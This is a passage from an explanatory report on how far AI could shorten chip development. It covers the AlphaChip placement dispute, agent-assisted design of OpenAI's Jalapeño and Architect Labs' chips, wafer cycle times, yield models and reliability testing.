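| Cadence | −1.02 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | −1.26 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | Under 12 hours |

The human layout had by far the worst reward and the best timing. This suggests the reward is a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip, at least when comparing layouts from different methods. AlphaChip came much closer to the human layout on the smaller Ariane, where the two had similar timing.

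Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the cost formula in AlphaChip's reward ranked 30 of its layouts for Ariane in the same order as results for the finished chip. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.40 for wirelength and 0.32 for power, but below 0.1 for timing. Goldie and colleagues had replied to similar figures from the first test that AI training often relies on a weak substitute for the real goal, and that the formula's weights need adjusting for older technologies. The new figures come from a 7-nanometre design, so the second point doesn't explain them, although different weights might still help.

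Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. On Ariane, pre-trained and untrained networks took about equally long to reach a good layout. Pre-training mattered more on an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, where the untrained network failed to learn. The pre-trained network produced a layout after 189 hours, but simulated annealing took ten hours to produce one that used an estimated 12 percent less wire.

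Google's side was also right that AlphaChip did not need a good initial placement from commercial software. The 2023 test had found that such a placement reduced AlphaChip's wirelength by 7 to 10 percent, but it no longer mattered in the updated test, which used newer code and longer training. Goldie and colleagues had found the same on a TPU block.

They had also complained that the 2023 comparison used commercial software released years after their method. The San Diego group therefore ran versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 of Cadence's program on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The three versions gave similar results, and even the oldest, 19.1, produced a layout with about 13 percent less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's.

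### Tests that only Google can run

The public tests are strong evidence against the claim that AlphaChip generally beats older methods. They don't measure how it performs on TPU blocks, which may differ from the public designs in ways that suit AlphaChip. Google's researchers can pre-train it on earlier blocks that resemble the new one, and Markov accepts that this pre-training could make it useful when engineers revise a design repeatedly.

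Goldie and colleagues describe a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts on their final measurements without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. This is the best evidence in Google's favour, but software licences prevent the company from naming the losing programs. Nobody outside Google can repeat the test, or check how much time the human designers had or whether the pre-training blocks were nearly the same as the test blocks.

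The two accounts from inside Google also contradict each other. The unpublished study found that simulated annealing did better on TPU blocks, while Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip beat simulated annealing when run with simple scripts they gave the reviewing committee. Google could settle much of the dispute by releasing a few old blocks or publishing results on public benchmarks. When Communications of the ACM asked for benchmark results in 2024, the company did not provide any.

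Google points instead to the chips it has made. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p, 25 in the sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) also reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

These numbers show that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, which has not been shown for most academic methods, but not that another program would have done worse. Markov suspects that Google used AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed, partly because companies like to use their own tools. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts and would not risk a product worth billions of dollars to support a research paper. That is plausible, but a company can have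 good commercial reasons to use a tool that is only adequate.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by an outside group. Their own test left out one of Google's improvements, using the newer program DREAMPlace to position the clusters of standard cells, because they wanted to evaluate the original claim. The current version of AlphaChip may therefore be better than their figures suggest. Other researchers are changing the reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning it from expert layouts, which makes sense given how badly the human experts' work on BlackParrot scored under the fixed formula.

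### How much time a perfect placer could save

The *Nature* paper did not break down a chip's schedule by stage. Markov points out that its baseline of days or weeks might have included idle time or changes to the design itself. In the updated test, human experts placed the macros of each design in under 12 hours, and Cadence's program never took more than two hours. So the months that Google mentioned probably consist mostly of repeated rounds of adjusting a placement, running the later software and finding new timing problems, often while the circuit is still changing. With a better placer, engineers would need fewer rounds, but each round would still include the other steps.

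A generous estimate puts an upper limit on the time that better macro placement could save. If a chip takes 24 months from specification to tested silicon, including three months for macro placement, a perfect, instantaneous placer would shorten the project by one eighth, to 21 months. For a new kind of hardware, the saving is a smaller share of the total development time. Hafnium oxide memory has taken about nineteen years so far. If its developers had made four test chips and spent three months on macro placement for each, a perfect placer would have saved one year, or about 5 percent.

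Even that is probably too high. An early test chip for a new memory consists largely of one small cell repeated many times, so it has few macros to place. The difficult layout work is in the cell and the circuits that read it, and macro placement doesn't help with either. AlphaChip's central idea is to learn from earlier blocks, which is also of little use for a technology that has none. The researchers who led AlphaChip have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to design whole chips.

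## AI that designs whole chips

Placing the macros is a small part of designing a chip. Companies now also use large language models to write the logic, look for errors in it and run the software that turns it into a layout. OpenAI has manufactured a chip designed with this kind of help and says the design took nine months. How much these methods could speed up the development of a new kind of hardware depends on what information a model needs about the chip's devices.

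### The design flow and the agent's loop

Engineers turn a chip's specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data move between registers (small storage cells) at each tick of the chip's clock. Synthesis software converts this code into logic gates for the layout. Before tape-out, the engineers adjust the design until every signal arrives before the next tick, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

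Verification goes on throughout the design process. Engineers simulate the RTL with many inputs and track coverage, the share of the code and planned functions that the tests have exercised. ETN's *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?* ranks verification among the hardest and slowest parts of the work.

Much of the design time goes into repeated rounds of revision. Say the clock ticks once a nanosecond, but the result of a multiplication takes 1.2 nanoseconds to arrive. The engineers can slow the clock, which slows the rest of the chip. They can spread the multiplication over two ticks, which needs extra registers and delays the answer. Or they can rewrite the multiplier so that signals pass through fewer gates. After a rewrite, they have to check that the multiplier still gives the right answers, then repeat the synthesis and layout, because the new version may take more space or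 delay a signal elsewhere.

An agent (a language model that can run other programs and read their output) can take over such rounds. In September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced that they would train a model for this, GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026). An engineer will set a goal, such as lower power. According to *OpenAI, Synopsys team up to build GPT model for AI-powered chip design* (Raj, 2026), the agent will then run the design tools, interpret the results and change the design, repeating these steps until it has a verified result for the engineer to review. The companies have not given a release date.

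The agent still depends on the older tools, partly because they catch its mistakes. For digital logic, software can often prove that two versions of a circuit give the same output for every possible input. An agent can therefore try many rewrites and keep only the correct ones.

Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, who works at NVIDIA and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks that these checks now limit progress more than a shortage of ideas does. In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, he describes a system that worked on problems from 85 recent papers. It produced a workable idea in 95 percent of 475 runs, each of which took 10 to 20 minutes. These ideas were only proposals, and an engineer would still need an accurate simulator to find out which were worth building.

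In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI tested five of its models on two complete but very small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. It asked them to make each core complete more instructions per second. This speed is the number of instructions per clock tick multiplied by the number of ticks per second, and a change that improves one can harm the other. For example, a core that completes 0.5 instructions per tick at 100 megahertz completes 50 million per second. If a redesign raises instructions per tick to 0.6 but slows the clock to 80 megahertz, the core completes only 48 million per second. Designs scored zero if they failed a correctness check or grew to more than 16 times the original area.

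The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average on both cores. All five models scored higher on a second task, which gave them written requirements instead of a finished core. OpenAI warns that the higher scores may be partly an artefact, since a design made from scratch could leave out features that the test programs hardly used. OpenAI also estimated the clock speeds before layout, when these estimates are least reliable.

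### Jalapeño's nine months

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is an accelerator for inference, which means running models after they have been trained. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which also makes custom processors for other firms. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip in June, it said the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for advanced high-performance chips.

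The development time depends on where the count starts. At Hot Chips, an engineering conference in August, OpenAI's engineers counted from the first RTL code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The company had been working on the architecture since late 2024, before that code was written. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. A summary line in the June announcement gives nine months "from design to production", although volume production had not begun.

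| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First hiring, start of design work | Mid-2024 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 |
| First RTL code | About February 2025, counting back nine months |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Public announcement of working samples | June 2026 |
| Revised version in the factory | August 2026 |
| First deployment, as planned | End of 2026 |
| Most of the planned output | Late 2027 |

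The samples reached the laboratory before June, but accounts differ on when. According to the timeline at Hot Chips, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was running on the chip in early 2026. Shan and colleagues count only three months of work with real silicon by late August, which would put the start around May.

Deployment had apparently not begun by early December 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that production qualification was still under way and that first deployment was planned by the end of the year. On 1 December OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. There seems to have been no public report of a working deployment since. OpenAI could still have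 met its year-end target, since a first installation may be small, but Shan and colleagues expected OpenAI and its data-centre partners to be collecting reliability data until January.

Even on the original plan, the first deployment comes 13 months after tape-out, longer than the nine months of logic and layout work. During that time the factory makes the chips, engineers test them, and the factory makes a revised version, which OpenAI expects to deliver about 25 percent more performance for the same power. Nvidia taped out its Rubin processor a month before Jalapeño and was starting to ship systems in August 2026, so an experienced supplier can complete these later steps faster, and any speed advantage OpenAI has came from the design work.

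### How much of the speed came from AI

OpenAI's best evidence for AI's contribution concerns the quality of the circuits. At Hot Chips it compared AI-assisted circuits with versions by human designers, and Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists the results:

| Circuit | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 56% |
| Unit that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers | 21% |
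| Accumulator for 32-bit numbers | 10% |
| Matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication | 10% less area |
| Vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers | 8% less area |

The 56 percent figure is hard to interpret. ServeTheHome lists it among gains in power, performance and area without saying which it measures, and Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions. OpenAI later described a multiplier that needed about 15 percent less area and one clock tick instead of two, but it is unclear whether this is the same circuit. The later account also gives the saving in the vector unit as 13 percent instead of 8, possibly because it counts only the standard cells.

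Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these savings apply only to parts of the chip. If, for example, the matrix units took up 30 percent of the silicon and the vector units 10 percent, savings of 10 and 13 percent respectively would shrink the whole chip by 4.3 percent. That is still a respectable gain for a product that OpenAI wants in very large numbers, and the company says the changes worked in the manufactured chip.

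OpenAI says AI shortened the rounds of design, measurement and verification, and that engineers could make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. But a smaller multiplier does not show that the project finished sooner, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of the months saved or a comparison with a similar project without AI. The models were also much weaker than today's. OpenAI began with o3-mini in early 2025, and most of the design work took place that year.

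Broadcom's contribution is just as hard to isolate. OpenAI attributes the nine months to close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience in turning a design into silicon, and the use of AI for "parts of" the design and optimisation. A company like Broadcom normally brings tested designs for standard parts, such as the connections to memory and to other chips, and reusing them can save a lot of design and verification work. Neither company has said which existing blocks went into Jalapeño, so outsiders can't work out how much time reuse saved. The racks use Broadcom's existing Tomahawk switches, but those are separate chips. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the design, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and an unusually strong team.

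If the design would have taken 18 months without AI, and AI deserves credit for the whole difference, the project would have needed 39 months from first hiring to planned deployment instead of 30. AI would then have saved a little under a quarter of the total. The true share is probably smaller, because some of the credit belongs to Broadcom's blocks and the team's experience.

OpenAI has since applied newer models to AMD's circuits. It reports improvements of up to 14 percent on parts of AMD's leading GPU, and describes this as roughly a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing. The AMD work is better evidence of speed than the Jalapeño figures because the starting point was already heavily optimised, though the "year" is OpenAI's own estimate. It also means that new kinds of hardware designed with AI's help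 would have to compete with GPUs improved in the same way.

### Programming a new chip

AI may have saved more time on the software, after the tape-out. An accelerator needs kernels, short programs for common operations such as multiplying matrices, and engineers have to tune them to the chip. Many new accelerators perform poorly because they lack good kernels. Using Codex and a recent model, OpenAI's team got three language models that were not in its original plan running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. On selected parts of one of the three, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

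Shan and colleagues saw some of this when they visited OpenAI's laboratory. In less than two weeks, throughput more than doubled at some settings. OpenAI supplied the benchmark numbers, but the visitors watched the runs and confirmed that the answers were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips.

AI agents that rewrite programs for new chips could help unconventional hardware a good deal. Neuromorphic machines, for example, lack shared software frameworks, and few customers will rewrite their own programs for a chip that might be discontinued. But OpenAI made the task easier for agents in ways that a start-up with a new device might find hard to copy. It designed its Jalapeño chip to be predictable for AI programmers and built a simulator that comes within 5 percent of the chip's measured performance. A digital chip also gives the same answer every time, so a wrong kernel is fairly easy to detect.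 On an analogue chip, whose answers always contain some noise, an agent would have to distinguish programming errors from the device's normal behaviour.

### Redwood and Ricursive Intelligence

The start-up Architect Labs claims much more autonomy for its AI than OpenAI does. In August 2026 it presented Redwood, an accelerator for small language models. Two people defined the specification, and the company says its system then wrote and verified the logic and produced the firmware, all in under two weeks. When the specification changed, a new version was running in less than 48 hours, according to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026).

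Redwood runs only on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure with software. Running a design on an FPGA is a good test of whether its logic works, and the first version that Architect Labs loaded reportedly showed no errors. But the company had not taped out Redwood by September, so the two weeks don't include the final layout, manufacturing or any later steps. They correspond to only the first part of Jalapeño's nine months, and Redwood is a much simpler chip.

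The company's claim that Redwood will beat Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, is a projection:

| | Clock | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Nano on an FPGA, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 | Not given |
| Redwood Nano as a finished chip, projected | Not given | 49 | 1.335 watts |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 watts |

The projection gives Redwood 1.75 times the speed and 3.4 times the performance per watt. The 49 tokens almost exactly match the FPGA result scaled to the Jetson's clock speed (12.1 × 1,020 / 250 ≈ 49). So Architect Labs probably assumed that a finished chip would reach about that clock speed and that its memory would keep up. Memory often limits how fast a language model can produce text, and a faster processor clock does not make the memory faster.

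Redwood's projected speed could fall in layout, as it did for another of the company's designs. Frostbite, a general-purpose processor, reached 800 megahertz in early synthesis but only 500 in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. If Redwood lost the same proportion, its 49 tokens a second would fall to about 31, slightly more than the Jetson's 28. Architect Labs is working on a tape-out with TSMC, which should provide a real measurement, but the Redwood projection assumes a Samsung process, so the two may not be directly comparable.

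Ricursive Intelligence has shown less evidence. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip at Google, launched the company in December 2025 to speed up every stage of chip design (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). In October 2026 they said their software optimises a whole chip at once, whereas engineers usually divide it into dozens of blocks. According to Infobae, the software produces unusual, wavy layouts, and the founders promised to share details later. They announced no new contracts with manufacturers and no dates for volume production. Investors have put in more than $300 million, but neither the launch statement nor the October presentation, as Infobae reported it, included measurements from a chip. Until the company publishes some, its main credential is AlphaChip, whose advantage over older software is disputed.

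Goldie's argument for fast design applies to unusual hardware. She says that a company has to be very selective if a chip takes one or two years to design, but that a design time of one week would make chips for specialised uses worthwhile. Faster design would also let a laboratory try more circuits around a new device. But the one-week design time is hypothetical, and the laboratory would still have to pay for the masks and wait for the wafers.

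### Devices without a design kit

Jalapeño, Redwood and Frostbite are all made of ordinary digital transistors. An agent can look in the factory's process design kit to see how fast a gate switches and how much power it uses. Much of this information does not exist yet for a new kind of device.

An agent designing the circuit that reads a new type of memory cell needs to know how much the cells differ from each other, which it cannot work out by reasoning. For example, suppose a cell that stores a one passes a current of 10 microamperes on average, a cell that stores a zero passes 2, and the circuit treats anything above 6 as a one. If the currents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 microampere, about 3 reads in 100,000 will be wrong, which standard error correction could handle. If the standard deviation is 2 microamperes, more than 2 percent will be wrong, and the memory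 is close to useless without a different circuit. To find the standard deviation, someone has to make and measure thousands of cells, preferably on several wafers, and repeat this whenever the factory changes the process.

A preliminary kit, such as the one GlobalFoundries released for resistive memory, lets designers start earlier, but an agent may exploit errors in its device model. An agent that compares thousands of designs will tend to favour those that the errors make look too good. Human designers face the same problem, but they try fewer designs and may notice when a result seems implausible. Agents made a similar mistake early in the Frostbite project, when they wrote a 141-page plan. Architect Labs deleted it after producing the first RTL because many of its numbers were "well off what was physically possible". Digital design tools could expose those errors, but with a new device,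 the first reliable check may be the finished test chip.

Analogue circuits also lack a good equivalent of the proof that two digital circuits behave identically. Their output varies continuously with voltage, temperature and noise, so engineers simulate many conditions and decide how much error they can accept. Tom's Hardware reports that Synopsys has announced an agent for analogue design and plans to make it available in late 2026. It should be useful for the analogue parts of ordinary silicon chips, which have mature device models.

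Another difficulty is the shortage of training data for new kinds of hardware. Cognichip, a start-up, has trained its own chip-design models on more than ten million samples, some of them synthetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. By contrast, the Stanford group that fitted models of two-dimensional transistors had data from 51 real devices. Photonic and superconducting processors also have much less existing design code for a model to learn from.

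This may be a smaller obstacle than the missing device models. Frostbite is based on interaction nets, a little-used way of computing from 1990 in which a program is a network and the chip repeatedly rewrites pairs of connected points. Architect Labs says its agents began without a preferred architecture, read the research literature and built their own simulations. In simulation, the design delivered 3.83 times the performance per watt of a conventional core on 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning. The company won't name that core, and Frostbite has not been made as a physical chip. Still, the result suggests that agents can work on an architecture with few precedents if it uses familiar transistors.

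For unfamiliar devices, the manufactured examples are much smaller. Photonics researchers have made and measured several components whose shapes came from optimisation programs. One of these, Hiesener and colleagues' converter for light beams, lost less light than the conventional version. Each program adjusted a single part to meet a goal that a person had set. A photonic processor would also need lasers, detectors, electronic controls and a way to correct errors that build up from one component to the next. Success with a converter is weak evidence that an agent could design the rest.

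The benefit should vary considerably between kinds of hardware. Neuromorphic and reversible designs that use ordinary transistors can rely on existing design kits, so agents could help with nearly the whole chip. An analogue in-memory processor with a new type of cell also contains a lot of ordinary circuitry, such as the controllers, the links to other chips and the logic that collects the results. Agents could already design much of this circuitry while people work on the cells. Superconducting logic needs different models even for its basic gates.

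When the devices are new, faster design could be most useful for learning about them. A team might use an agent to prepare fifty versions of a read circuit for one test chip, instead of the five the team would otherwise have time for. The wafer would take as long to make, but the team would learn more from it and might need fewer wafers before the kit is good enough to use.

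## Fabrication, yield and reliability testing

After the design stage, further progress depends on making wafers. An advanced factory takes about four months to make one, and a new process usually needs several rounds before enough of the chips work. Engineers then have to test the chips in an oven for weeks or months to show that they will last for years. AI can shorten some of these rounds and may reduce their number, but with a new material, engineers first have to find out what can go wrong.

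### A wafer's route through the factory

A modern wafer is a silicon disc 300 millimetres across that travels in a carrier with up to 24 others. Each layer requires deposition, lithography and etching, often with a plasma (an electrically charged gas), followed by cleaning and measurement. The factory builds the transistors first and then the wiring on top of them. The whole sequence has about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

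Cycle time is the time from the first step to the last. The 2021 figures below come from a US Semiconductor Industry Association text republished by EMSNow, and the others come from Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Rapidus is a new Japanese contract chipmaker that hopes to compete on speed.

| Production | Cycle time |
|---|---|
| Industry average, 2021 | About 12 weeks |
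| Advanced processes, 2021 | 14 to 20 weeks |
| Typical 2-nanometre process, 2025 | 120 days (17 weeks) |
| Rapidus's target for ordinary wafers | 50 days |
| Rapidus's target for urgent wafers | 15 days |

Packaging and final testing can add another six weeks. Ishimaru of Rapidus says an advanced wafer takes nearly six months, though his company has an interest in making the usual wait look long.

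Wafers spend much of the cycle time waiting. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), which proposes an AI system for directing the flow of wafers, divides cycle time into processing, waiting and transport. Rapidus aims to finish an ordinary wafer in 50 days and an urgent one in 15. Both need the same processing, so if Rapidus meets both targets, the ordinary wafer will spend at least 35 days waiting.

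Queues form because factories keep their expensive machines busy. For a single machine with wafers arriving at random, the average wait is given by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + C²) / 2

S is the average processing time, ρ is the share of the time the machine is busy, and C measures how much the processing time varies. For a step that averages one hour, with C equal to 1, the average wait is four hours if the machine is busy 80 percent of the time, nine hours at 90 percent and nineteen at 95 percent. A real factory has several machines for each kind of step and many products, so these numbers are only a guide. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* describes a comparison of the theory with a year and a half of data from a working factory.

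Batches also cause delays. A lithography machine prints wafers one at a time, so most of the 25 wafers in a carrier are idle at any moment. Rapidus wants to process wafers individually at every step. Ishimaru supports the idea with a simulation from 2000 in which cycle times were 40 to 60 percent shorter, with the larger reduction for smaller carriers. However, this approach uses the machines less efficiently. Tom's Hardware reports no sign that TSMC, which has far more customers waiting for capacity, plans to do the same.

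### Defects and yield

A speck of dust or a break in a wire can ruin a chip. If fatal defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has AD defects on average. The share of chips with none is the Poisson yield:

Y = exp(−AD)

In August 2024, Intel's 18A process had 0.4 defects per square centimetre, according to TechPowerUp. For a chip of one square centimetre, the formula gives exp(−0.4), or 67 percent. A mature process has a defect density of 0.1 to 0.2, as TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* notes. The effect on yield depends heavily on the size of the chip:

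| Defects per cm² | Yield at 0.25 cm² | Yield at 1 cm² | Yield at 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 61% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 67% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 90% | 45% |

The first column is about the size of a small test chip and the last is close to that of a large AI accelerator. A new memory could therefore have a high yield on a test chip and a very low one in an accelerator. The figures in the last column are too pessimistic, though. *Yield models* explains that the formula works well for chips of up to about 0.25 square centimetres with less than one expected defect each, but tends to underestimate the yield of large ones. Real defects often cluster, so several may fall on one chip while its neighbours have none. Designers of large chips also include spare parts that can replace faulty ones.

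The defect densities of the steps add up, so their yields multiply. With 5,000 steps and a total of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each step can add on average only one fatal defect per 70 wafers. If a new memory layer adds another 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the small test chip's yield hardly changes, but the eight-square-centimetre chip's yield falls by more than half.

### Why engineers have to make the wafers

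The formula covers only random defects. Semiconductor Engineering reports that systematic problems, which affect the same feature on many chips, have become the greater concern in the most advanced processes. These problems often come from interactions between steps that are far apart in the process. Heat from a late step can move impurities that engineers placed in the transistors weeks earlier. A film under tension can bend the wafer slightly, so that a pattern printed twenty layers later is misaligned. An etch can leave residue that is too thin to see but raises the resistance of a wire, and engineers find the problem only when they test the finished circuit.

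A process with 5,000 steps has about 12.5 million pairs of steps, and most steps have several settings. Engineers cannot test all the combinations, and a simulator includes only the interactions that people already understand. To save time, engineers send some wafers through a short section of the sequence and measure the result. This works well for adjusting an etch, but it misses any effect of the skipped steps, so they eventually need to run wafers through the full sequence.

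The number of rounds this takes varies widely. The industry association's 2021 text allows about 24 weeks to perfect a process and raise its yield. The research firm Futurum says in *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* that factories once reached commercial yields three to six months after a chip's tape-out and now need about a year for advanced chips. At 120 days per run, a year leaves time for three complete runs in sequence. The factory starts many more groups of wafers in that time because it does not wait for one to finish before starting the next, but engineers can act on the final results only about three times.

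Intel's 18A took longer. Its defect density was 0.4 in August 2024 and had fallen to the mature range of 0.1 to 0.2 in 2026, according to an analyst's report cited by TechSpot. That improvement took up to two years, enough time for about six complete runs in sequence, and Intel had already been developing the process for some time before 2024. 18A introduced a new transistor shape and power delivery from the back of the wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers*, the yield varied widely from one wafer to the next early in production. Such variation makes yield harder to improve because engineers need longer to tell whether a change has helped.

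According to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*, Intel has described a yield improvement of about 7 percent a month as usual in the industry for a new process. Raising yield from 30 to 70 percent would take about a year if that figure is a relative gain, or about six months if it means percentage points.

Intel's next process, 14A, may improve faster. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* gives a reported defect density of 0.5 in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. TrendForce (2026) reports that Intel's finance chief called this the fastest reduction since the 22-nanometre process, but cautions that Intel may now count defects differently and that a low density does not guarantee a good yield. A start-up with a new memory cell should expect slower improvement, because 14A uses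 mostly familiar materials and Intel has developed such processes for decades.

### Bringing in a new material

Before a factory can improve the yield of chips made with a new material, it has to allow the material in. Copper and gold atoms spread quickly through hot silicon and make transistors leak current. Chipmakers use copper for wiring, but they surround it with barrier layers and keep it away from the machines that make transistors. Wafers with an unfamiliar metal could contaminate a shared chamber and spoil other customers' chips, so engineers first measure how much of the metal escapes and whether cleaning removes it. The factory may also have to set aside some machines for it.

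Heat is another constraint. Finished copper wiring and the insulators around it can generally withstand about 400 °C, so a memory built on top of finished circuits has to form below that temperature. It also has to withstand any later heating. The Florida group that tested predicted compounds reheated some of its samples at 1,000 °C. A compound that forms only at such temperatures would be of little use above the wiring, however good its calculated properties.

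The factory also needs machines that can deposit and etch the material. Many deposition tools work with gases, so a chemist has to find a compound that carries the right element, evaporates easily and reacts cleanly on the wafer. Plasma etching has to turn the unwanted film into a gas. Several metals don't readily form gases, and removing them by ion bombardment instead can damage the device or leave metal on its sides.

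Even a large chipmaker can adopt a new material too early. Intel replaced some of the wiring in its 10-nanometre process with cobalt, although the equipment maker Applied Materials had warned that its tools were not ready. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* lists this among the reasons Intel lost a three-year lead over its competitors.

### Ordering machines and building factories

If an existing production line can make the new device, most of the equipment is already in place. TSMC's 3-nanometre process reuses 85 to 90 percent of the tools from its 5-nanometre process, so the company can convert a line fairly easily. A new material may need only one or two extra kinds of machine. But manufacturers build large tools to order, which often takes many months, and a tool for a new material may first have to be developed.

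A new factory takes longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that building one takes two to three years and raising its output takes another one to two (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). Rapidus, which emphasises speed, is on a similar schedule. Converge Digest reports that the company broke ground in September 2023, received its first extreme ultraviolet machine fifteen months later and started its first wafers in June 2025. It had working transistors twelve days later, but it does not plan mass production until 2027.

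AI has so far modestly sped up construction for companies that already know what to build. *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, describes a North American project in which scheduling software found more than 90 possible improvements and shortened the work by two months, or 10 percent. TSMC says that using AI to compare and adjust the settings of newly installed machines cut the time to validate them by more than 20 percent.

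### A thousand hours in the oven

A chip that works when it leaves the factory may fail two years later, so in reliability qualification engineers speed up ageing with heat and higher voltage. The standard test runs 231 chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C, according to Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile*. The chips normally pass only if none of them fail.

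Many kinds of damage depend on atoms or charges crossing an energy barrier, the activation energy Eₐ. Higher temperatures make such crossings more frequent. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster the damage proceeds in the oven than in use:

AF = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvins. Suppose the chip will run at 55 °C, which is 328 K, and the oven is at 125 °C, or 398 K. The difference between the two fractions is 0.000536. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV,

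AF = exp(0.7 / 0.0000862 × 0.000536) = exp(4.35) ≈ 77.

The 1,000 hours in the oven are therefore equivalent to 77,000 hours of use, or about nine years. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives the same acceleration factor for this case.

Testing at a higher temperature takes less time. At 150 °C the acceleration factor is 258, so 300 hours represent almost exactly as much use as 1,000 hours at 125 °C. Texas Instruments says that most modern chips undergo this shorter test. It saves about four weeks without AI, but the extra heat can cause damage that would never occur at 55 °C.

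The test also puts an upper limit on the failure rate. When N chips run for H hours without a failure, Analog Devices calculates this limit, at 60 percent confidence, as 0.92 / (N × H × AF), where AF is the acceleration factor. For 231 chips, the limit is about 52 failures per billion hours of operation. It depends on the acceleration factor, and so on the activation energy that the engineers assumed.

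### When the activation energy is unknown

For ordinary silicon chips, 0.7 eV is a reasonable average based on long experience. Nobody has such experience with a new material, and a wrong value makes a large difference:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor, 125 °C to 55 °C | Use represented by 1,000 hours | Test needed to represent ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months | 19 months |
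| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 0.7 eV | 77 | 9 years | 7 weeks |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 57 years | 1 week |

If the true activation energy is 0.5 eV and the engineers assume 0.7 eV, a chip could pass the standard test and start to fail in its third year.

To measure the activation energy, engineers have to let devices fail at two or more temperatures. Suppose half of one group fails within 4,000 hours at 125 °C, and half of another within 1,200 hours at 150 °C. The ratio of the two times gives an activation energy of 0.70 eV and a typical life of 35 years at 55 °C. If the second group had lasted 1,500 hours, the result would be 0.57 eV and 16 years. Those 300 extra hours, less than two weeks, would more than halve the predicted life, so engineers need large groups and preferably a third temperature. The 125 °C test alone takes five and a half months.

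The calculation also assumes a single kind of damage. A device can fail in several ways, each with its own activation energy, so the failure that appears first in a hot oven may not be the one that appears first in use. Some failures depend more on voltage or humidity than on temperature, and *EDR-4704A*, a guideline from the Japanese industry group JEITA, has separate models for them. For silicon, engineers know the main mechanisms, such as metal atoms drifting along a wire or an insulator breaking down under a constant voltage, and design tests for each. With a new material, they may discover a mechanism only when devices fail for no obvious reason.

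If the chips fail this test, the factory has to make new ones. Another round can take about 29 weeks, with 17 for the wafers, up to six for packaging and six for testing in the oven. If the process needs two corrections, the three rounds can take more than a year and a half.

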